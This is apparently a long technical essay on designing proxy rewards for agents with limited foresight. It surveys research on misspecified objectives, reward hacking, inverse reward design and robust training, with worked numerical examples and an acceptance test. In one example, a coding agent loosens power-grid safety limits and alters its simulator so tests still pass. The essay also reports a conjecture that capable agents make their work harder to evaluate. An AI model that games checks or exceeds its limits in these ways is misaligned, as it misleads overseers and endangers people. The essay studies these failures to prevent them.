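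It is also unclear how far these gains carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks there than the benchmark suggests. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. A new model may therefore need a weaker correction for one kind of work and the old correction for another.

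A time horizon measures how long a person needs for a task, not how many moves ahead the model plans. A program that fixes one failing test at a time, never planning past the next fix, may finish a job that takes a person all day. If planning horizons grew at the same rate as time horizons, going from three moves to four would take about three months with a doubling time of seven months, or about six weeks with tenfold growth per year. METR's data are not enough to tell whether this is happening, but they do suggest that a reward tuned to one model may soon be used to train or direct a very different one.

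### When the proxy leaves something out

So far, the designer's objective has included everything the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the agent's objective leaves some of those things out. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes. The designer wants more of each, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, increasing one attribute means reducing another. The agent keeps improving its own objective for as long as it can.

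If this process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could still give up a little more of an omitted attribute in exchange for one that counts. The outcome is not always bad, because the minimum may be tolerable. For the designer's losses to grow without limit, two conditions have to hold:

- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the designer. (Formally, the possible states that meet any given standard form a compact set.)
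- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh whatever the designer gains elsewhere.

Under these conditions, the result holds for every choice of attributes to include and every method of optimisation. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the first condition to hold. The more of an attribute there is, the less the designer gains from spending resources to increase it.

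Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and judges the system by their sum. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The next table shows a case with illustrative starting values, under the assumptions that the two included attributes rise together and that no attribute can fall below zero.

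| Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works well at first because the system begins with too little of what the proxy rewards. After the midpoint, every further gain in the proxy score lowers the designer's total. As the score rises by its last 0.14, the designer's total falls by nearly 1.9. The proxy would look excellent if the agent were too weak to get past the second row. The loss here is modest because the attribute can't fall below zero. The unlimited losses in the theorem could occur only with an attribute that can fall much further.

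Rayo and Robson's proxy avoids this problem as long as the designer's objective is complete, because it adds a correction to the whole objective. The theorem is more relevant to a designer who replaces the objective with a few convenient features, or who starts from an incomplete objective and corrects it for the agent's limited foresight. In the second case, a correction that improves the agent's planning would also help it sacrifice whatever the objective omits.

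Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to stop the agent from changing any omitted attribute. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the restriction can rule out any improvement. In the first row of the table, all the resources are in use. If diversity and well-being have to stay at 7, ad revenue and engagement quality can't rise together, and the designer's total stays at 16. The restriction is also hard to impose, because the agent has to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

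The second remedy is to replace the proxy at regular intervals. At each update, the designer includes the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, these are ad revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, when the designer should stop the agent. The guarantee assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources and that it changes the world only a little between updates. If the agent could destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the safest policy would be to switch the agent off immediately.

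Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The designer includes one attribute that is worth increasing and one that is worth reducing, while the agent holds the others fixed. In the example, trading diversity for ad revenue until both reach 5 raises the total from 16 to 18, and trading well-being for engagement quality raises it to 20. But to choose these pairs, the designer must know how much every attribute matters at each stage, including community well-being, which was left out because it was hard to measure. The agent also must not interfere with the updates.

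### Objectives fixed in advance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* goes further than this model by examining how much information a safe objective would need. Its theorem doesn't cover proxies that carry information about the environment, as deliberately designed ones do. The theorem also assumes that the designer sets the objective before the agent learns about the environment and, in the basic version, that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

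Under these assumptions, Marklund and colleagues show that the proxy *r̂* must contain at least this much information about the designer's true preferences *r\**:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,D(V^\dagger\,\|\,\varepsilon).$$

*V*† is the lowest value the designer would accept, and ε is roughly the value the designer would get from a capable agent that optimised an unrelated objective. *D* measures the gap between them in bits. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The probability *p* is the highest of these chances. If *p* is small, most good outcomes will turn out to be unachievable, so the designer needs to specify many alternatives.

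How demanding this is depends on the numbers. If the designer requires 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, an unrelated objective yields 0.001, and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, less than many ordinary data sets. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They offer these figures as illustrations rather than measurements, and the conclusion that a safe objective is impractical depends on them as much as on the theorem.

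The assumption that values are independent is also strong. Someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that similar blackouts are bad. A second version of the theorem allows this inference within groups of similar outcomes, but still treats the groups as independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays large, because similar outcomes are likely to be reachable or unreachable together. They leave more realistic forms of generalisation to later work.

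One example shows why fixing one fault at a time may not be enough. A utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid both actions, but a capable agent might find others that nobody had thought to forbid.

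Another theorem shows that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than the best policy chosen without information. This requires only that some of the policies tied for best without information do better than others in the real environment. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the limit. At the fork, bonuses of 3 and 1 work up to a horizon of three moves but fail at four, so a designer who didn't already know the limit could easily exceed it.

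### Qualities that nobody checks

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply an older economic model of workers who neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. The evaluation covers only some of these qualities. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the designer's objective, which it has absorbed to some extent.

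The first result is that an unchecked quality never gets more effort than is ideal, and usually gets less, so the overall outcome falls short of the ideal. This follows from the assumptions. But the ideal is an agent that perfectly pursues the designer's objective, and there may be no available design that achieves this. The result therefore doesn't show whether giving a limited agent a proxy is better or worse than giving it the designer's own objective.

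Some of the finer predictions fail because all the qualities share one budget of effort. Wang and Huang state that an agent will put too much effort into any quality the evaluation weights more heavily than the designer does. This can fail with three qualities, a budget of 9, and returns equal to the square root of effort. Suppose the designer gives each quality a weight of 1, the evaluation gives them weights of 1.2, 3 and 0, and the agent responds equally to both sets of weights. The agent then puts about 2 units of effort into the first quality, less than the 3 that would be best for the designer, even though the evaluation overweights that quality.

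| | First quality | Second quality | Third quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal effort | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Agent's effort | 1.99 | 6.59 | 0.41 |

The evaluation overweights the first quality, but the agent still neglects it because the evaluation overweights the second much more. A designer should therefore compare the weights with each other before predicting where the agent will spend too much effort.

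The second main result concerns agents with many tools. If each pair of tools creates a new way for the work to go wrong, the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of qualities that evaluation covers approaches zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, and cite their first result as proof that the distortion rises as coverage falls. The first result doesn't establish this, and their model contains counterexamples.

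Suppose each tool adds one quality, each pair of tools adds another, and the evaluation checks five qualities per tool. All qualities matter equally and have the same square-root returns, and the agent again responds equally to the evaluation and to the designer's objective. The last two columns show the loss compared with the ideal, first when the reward gives each checked quality the same weight the designer does, and then when it spreads the designer's total weight for all qualities over the checked ones.

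| Tools | Qualities | Share checked | Loss if each check keeps its weight | Loss if the total weight is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 9.9% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the first case, the loss rises and then falls as the evaluation covers less. An evaluation that covers very little diverts little effort, and the designer's objective guides the rest. The loss grows towards 100% only if the evaluation puts ever more weight on the few things it covers. More tools can make reward hacking much worse, but falling coverage alone is not enough to cause this.

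Wang and Huang also reject one overall score as a solution, arguing that a single number covers only one dimension of quality. But the designer's objective in their model is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an evaluation that reported it exactly would cause no distortion. A single score can therefore work if it responds to every quality in the right proportion, though that may be very hard to achieve.

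They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would begin making its work harder to evaluate, in addition to neglecting what the evaluation misses. Beyond that threshold, a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off. They offer only a partial argument for this, and the paper contains no experiments. To test the result about tools, they propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation ignores. To separate the two cases in the table, the experimenter would also have to vary how heavily the evaluation weights the qualities it checks.

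## Protecting the design against a wrong forecast

In the food-storage example, the correction gives the designer's estimate a weight of 0.8 whether or not winters have changed. A designer who suspects a change but doesn't know its size or direction can weaken the correction in advance. Rayo and Robson don't treat an uncertain bias, so the figures below come from an extension of their formula.

Suppose the designer's estimate still has an error variance of 1, and may also have a bias that is zero on average with a variance of 4. The total is 5, which makes the estimate slightly less reliable than the agent's, with its variance of 4. The best weight on the designer's estimate falls from 0.8 to

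$$\lambda=\frac{1/5}{1/5+1/4}\approx0.44,$$

and the penalty in the agent's utility falls from 4(*x* − *s*)² to 0.8(*x* − *s*)². The expected loss is then 2.22, compared with 3.36 for the old weight and 4 for no correction. The next table gives the loss for particular biases.

| Actual bias | Old correction (weight 0.8) | Weakened correction (weight 0.44) | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.43 | 4 |
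| 1 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 2.22 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.56 | 3.21 | 4 |
| 4 | 11.04 | 4.59 | 4 |

If there is no bias, the weakened correction does 0.63 worse than the old one. It does better once the bias exceeds about 1.2, and it remains better than no correction up to a bias of 3.6, compared with 2.24 for the old one. It also stays useful for longer as the agent improves. Without a bias, the designer's own objective does better only once the agent's variance falls below 0.29, compared with 0.67 for the old correction.

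The designer doesn't have to separate the bias from the ordinary error, because the average squared error of past forecasts estimates their combined size. But those forecasts have to come from periods that differed from one another, because records from a single stable climate would show only the ordinary error.

At the fork, the agent either enters B or doesn't, so weakening the bonus has no effect until it crosses a threshold. It helps to keep the bonus away from the values at which behaviour changes. If the agent can return to the start and the second move earns a bonus of 1, the bonus for entering B has to be between 1 and about 2.11. A bonus of 1.5 works until the final reward drops below about 6.8, while a bonus of 2 stops working below about 9.4. The bonus of 1.5 also still attracts the one-step agent if A's reward is up to 1.5.

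*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a related result for a leader who adds rewards to influence a follower. If the leader's best allocation of rewards lies strictly inside the range that produces the desired response, it still works when the follower is somewhat irrational in ways the leader didn't model, such as occasionally taking a slightly worse action. This kind of margin covers only small errors. If something blocks path B, every bonus above 1 still sends the one-step agent down that path.

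### Treating the reward as evidence

A second defence is to change how the agent interprets its reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers write a reward with particular environments in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those environments and weak evidence elsewhere. Their agent therefore works out which objectives the designer might have had, and acts cautiously where those objectives conflict.

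The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares a robot crosses. The designer wrote the weights *w̃* for a training environment *M̃*, but the true weights are *w\**. The method assumes that the designer chose *w̃* with probability

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

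Here ξ is the path the agent takes, φ(ξ) counts the features along it, and π is the designer's model of how the agent will behave when given *w̃*. The expectation is the true value of that behaviour. A higher β means a more skilful designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each possible *w\**.

In the test problem, Lavaland, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has dirt and grass but no lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero for every path. The formula therefore gives the same result whether the designer hates lava or loves it. The agent keeps its initial belief about lava and knows that the reward gives no information about whether lava is good or bad.

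Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then placed the robot on maps with 5% lava. It considered a sample of possible objectives and chose the path that did best under the worst of them. They compared how often it entered lava with how often a robot that took the reward literally did. In the simplest version, lava had its own feature, and the cautious robot learned to avoid it. In a second version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but one later registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The literal robot sometimes went for the false target, while the cautious one preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

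The harder versions had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those measurements. Every method did much worse when the reward instead depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

Worst-case planning has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. Its choices can also depend on an arbitrary zero point. If the designer's feature scale gives one of two options all zeros, that option scores zero under every possible objective, and the robot picks it unless the other scores above zero under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each path with the average features of the training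 behaviour, but they expect the right comparison to vary with the problem.

### Whether an agent can decode a deliberate proxy

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer is limited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the work of Singh and Sorg, in which the agent is limited and the designer is not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test a deliberate proxy, so the rest of this discussion is an inference from their formula.

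In the fork with a way back, an agent's reward includes the earlier bonuses of 3 for entering B and 1 for the second move. The agent considers two explanations: the bonuses are only a correction, or the designer values those two moves in themselves. The designer could have written the reward with or without the bonuses, and β is 1. The probability that the designer would include them depends on which agent the designer had in mind.

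| Agent the designer had in mind | If the bonuses are only a correction | If the designer values the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead | 99.92% | 99.998% |
| Looks all the way ahead | 0.03% | 97.8% |

The experiments used a near-optimal planner in the formula, which corresponds to the second row. A far-sighted agent loops forever with these bonuses, so a designer who wanted only the 10 would rarely have chosen them for it. An agent that assumes near-optimal planning therefore mistakes the correction for something the designer values. It concludes, by odds of about 3,200 to 1, that the designer wants it to enter B again and again.

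An agent that knows the designer was writing for a one-step planner finds both explanations almost equally good, and that uncertainty may be enough to keep it from looping. If it considers them equally likely, it counts half of each bonus, and a far-sighted agent then goes on to the 10. It would loop only if it assigned more than 68% probability to the explanation that the designer values the moves. If it plans for the worst case, it ignores the bonuses and goes straight to the 10.

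So decoding requires the agent to model the limits the proxy was meant to correct for. The one-step agent can't do this, because the formula assigns values to whole paths. If a more powerful program did the inference and gave the one-step agent the decoded objective, the agent would take A again.

The method is therefore more useful to a successor with enough foresight not to need the proxy. That successor needs a record of the environment the designer assumed and of the old agent's horizon. If the designer's own objective is also on record, the designer can give it to the successor directly instead of having the successor decode the proxy.

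### Designing for several environments

A proxy that relies on one forecast can fail if that forecast is wrong, so a designer might start from several. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward for each environment instead of one reward for all of them. Their method treats each reward as evidence about a common objective, multiplies the likelihoods together, and plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

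In the first study, 30 people adjusted weights for a grid world with five training maps. In the second, 60 people adjusted four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Writing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced regret (the true reward lost compared with the best behaviour) by 69.8% in new environments. The separate rewards still did better when Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the joint reward, so the benefit didn't come from the inference alone.

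In further experiments with five terrain types in total, dividing the work helped most when each map contained three or four of them. With two types per map, the problem was easy whether or not the work was divided, and with all five, the designer had to weigh all the types at once in both conditions. The reduction in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, whereas a real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

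When a proxy is deliberate, giving the agent only the objective shared by the separate designs removes the correction for its limited foresight. Suppose B is open in one environment and blocked in the other. A designer writing for a one-step agent would include the bonus in the first and leave it out of the second, even though the objective is the same in both. The designer can instead combine the two designs by making the bonus depend on something the agent can detect, such as a sign that B is open. If B is open half the time, the one-step agent then earns 4.55 on average, compared with 4.05 for a fixed bonus and 1 for no bonus.

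Separate designs may also conflict. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out that multiplying likelihoods fails when one source is confidently wrong, because every possible objective then looks very unlikely. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates behaviour from a mixture of two conflicting rewards and infers objectives that would explain it. They prove that following any of these objectives does at least as well on the true reward as following the worse of the two original rewards. This modest guarantee applies to a planner that can already optimise each reward over the whole task.

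A broader set of possible objectives protects against more mistakes but gives the agent less reason to act, as their kitchen example shows. An agent can make flour into dough, which can become cake or toast, or use the flour directly for pasta. One reward strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both slightly favour pasta. If at least one of the rewards is right, the agent should make dough, which keeps cake and toast possible. If each reward may be wrong about the meal it favours most, pasta could be the best meal, and the agent should leave the flour alone.

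### Searching for environments where the proxy fails

A designer can only prepare for environments that come to mind. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that suggests others. The program keeps a set of objectives that might be the true one, searches through candidate environments, and shows the designer the one where the designer's answer should rule out the most objectives. The designer revises the reward so that it also works in that environment, and the process repeats.

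They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane around other vehicles and traffic cones. They compared it with showing the designer random environments, or the ones that looked hardest because the obstacles were closest. With simulated designers, the environments the method proposed improved the reward faster than either alternative. The hard-looking ones often added little, since earlier revisions had already dealt with crowded roads. One of the most useful proposals was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward led to a crash.

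He and Dragan then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised rewards over four rounds. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as colliding or leaving the road. Some of the failures that the experts rated worst were near misses that broke none of the criteria, so a designer who looked only for violations would have overlooked them.

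The method works best if the candidates cover everything the agent will encounter later. It also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to plan with every objective under consideration for each candidate. There is no proof that the method will find the important failures.

The designer of a deliberate proxy knows the true objective, so they can run a simpler search and look directly for the environment where the proxy loses the most compared with that objective. For example, suppose the bonuses at the fork are 1.5 and 1, and the agent looks six moves ahead. If B is blocked, the proxy loses only 1, the reward the agent could have had from A. If the final reward is 6.7, the agent loops and the proxy loses 5.4. The worst case is a mild change in the forecast, which a designer who tested only the extremes would miss.

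### Robust training and repair

More recent methods aim to make training tolerate a bad proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the proxy. During training, an adversary picks whichever of these functions the agent's current policy scores worst on, and the agent learns to score as well as it can on that function. This gave higher average reward and less variation than an earlier method, ORPO, across a wide range of correlations.

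The assumption is reasonable when the proxy is an imperfect copy of the designer's objective. But a proxy that deliberately differs from that objective may have a low or even negative correlation with it, like the penalty for catching fish that suited Sorg's shorter-lived agent. Training against functions that resemble such a proxy wouldn't protect the designer's interests.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method that corrects a person's hand-written reward using their preferences between examples of behaviour. On benchmarks known for reward hacking, the method did much better than learning a reward from preferences alone, and better than other repair methods. A designer's first attempt is therefore useful even when it is flawed.

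But the repair is meant to bring the proxy closer to the person's true reward, and a limited agent may do worse with the true reward than with the proxy. A person who compares complete paths at the fork will prefer the one that reaches the 10, and a repair could fit that preference by raising the reward at the end of B and removing the bonus at the start. The one-step agent would then take A. A designer who repairs a deliberate proxy should accept a change only if the actual agent gets better results with it, no matter how accurate the new reward looks.

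### Changing the objective after a surprise

Even careful preparation leaves some errors that the agent must deal with in use. In *Coping with Complexity*, Cohen and Axelrod (1984) describe an agent that responds to such errors by changing what it values. The agent is a factory manager who decides how many hours of labour *x* to devote to production, with the rest going to maintenance. She believes that output is −*x*² + *b̂x* and estimates *b̂* from results. Real output is −*x*² + *bx* + *c*, where *c* is negative and represents theft she doesn't know about. She attributes the missing output to low labour productivity, so she underestimates *b* and schedules too little production.

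The manager can also come to like production work for its own sake, by an amount *w* per hour. She then chooses *x* = (*b̂* + *w*)/2. After each round, *w* changes according to

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{x_t-x_{t-1}}{|x_t|}\cdot\frac{D_t}{x_t},$$

where *D* is the surprise, meaning the utility she got minus the utility she expected. If she increased production and the result was better than expected, she likes the work more. The same happens if she cut production and the result was worse than expected.

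The next table uses example values of *b* = 100 and *c* = −500 in these equations. With these values, the best choice is 50 hours, which produces 2,000.

| Hours in the first round | Final output, fixed utility | Final hours, changing utility | Final output, changing utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,968 | 57.1 | 1,949 |
| 20 | 1,968 | 47.7 | 1,995 |
| 80 | 1,968 | 46.1 | 1,985 |

With fixed utility, the manager always settles at 44.4 hours. When she starts from 20 hours, the change in utility recovers most of the lost output, although she never learns about the theft and her beliefs stay wrong. Cohen and Axelrod found an improvement for many starting values, but not all. When she starts from 10 hours, the first surprises are so large that she overshoots and produces less than she would with a fixed utility. In this model *w* never falls while *c* is negative, so she never corrects the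 overshoot.

The example also shows that a wrong model may never produce a surprise. At 44.4 hours, the manager with fixed utility expects an output of 1,968 and gets exactly that. Her model is wrong, but it fits everything she sees, so she has no reason to question it. A single trial at 50 hours would reveal the error, because output would be 2,000 instead of the 1,936 she expected. A designer who wants to detect a bad forecast should therefore deliberately vary the conditions, for example by changing or removing the bonus on a small share of tasks.

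Revisions are also safer when the designer makes them. An agent that adjusts its own reward could increase *w* without improving the result, whereas the designer can check each change against the original objective. The revisions must also be frequent enough, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regular updates holds only if the agent changes the world a little at a time.

### An acceptance test

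These defences fail in different circumstances, so a designer should test a proxy before relying on it. The following procedure combines them.

1. Run the actual agent with the proxy and with the designer's own objective, and score both by the designer's measure. Use new random numbers and several versions of the agent, because a search can overfit a reward to one learner.
2. Repeat the comparison with shorter and longer planning horizons. Plain bonuses tend to fail when the agent looks further ahead, while wrong potentials do the most damage when it looks less far.
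3. Test environments that played no part in the design, including the worst ones that a search can find.
4. Change each quantity in the forecast until the proxy stops beating the designer's own objective, and compare that break-even point with the errors in past forecasts.
5. Before deployment, write down what will trigger a redesign and what the agent will do in the meantime.

The table shows part of this test for the fork with a way back and bonuses of 1.5 and 1. Each cell gives the designer's return first with the designer's own objective, then with the proxy.

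| Reward at the end of B | Looks 1 move ahead | Looks 3 moves ahead | Looks 6 moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, as forecast | 1 / 8.1 | 8.1 / 8.1 | 8.1 / 8.1 |
| 9 | 1 / 7.29 | 7.29 / 7.29 | 7.29 / 7.29 |
| 6.7 | 1 / 5.43 | 5.43 / 5.43 | 5.43 / 0 |
| 0 (blocked) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The proxy is worth using for the one-step agent unless B is likely to be blocked. It doesn't help an agent that looks three or more moves ahead, and it can do serious harm when the agent looks six moves ahead. It would therefore be sensible to reconsider the proxy after any upgrade that lets the agent see the end of B, even if results under the proxy still look perfect.

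In the storage example, suppose the designer uses the original weight of 0.8 and learns after each winter how much food was needed. The trigger for a redesign could be an average estimation error of more than 1.12 in either direction, which is half the break-even bias. After one winter, this rule gives a false alarm 26% of the time when there is no bias, and misses a break-even bias of 2.24 about 13% of the time. After four winters, those rates fall to 2.5% and just over 1%. If four winters is too long to risk the original correction, the designer can start with the weakened one and strengthen it as the forecasts prove accurate.
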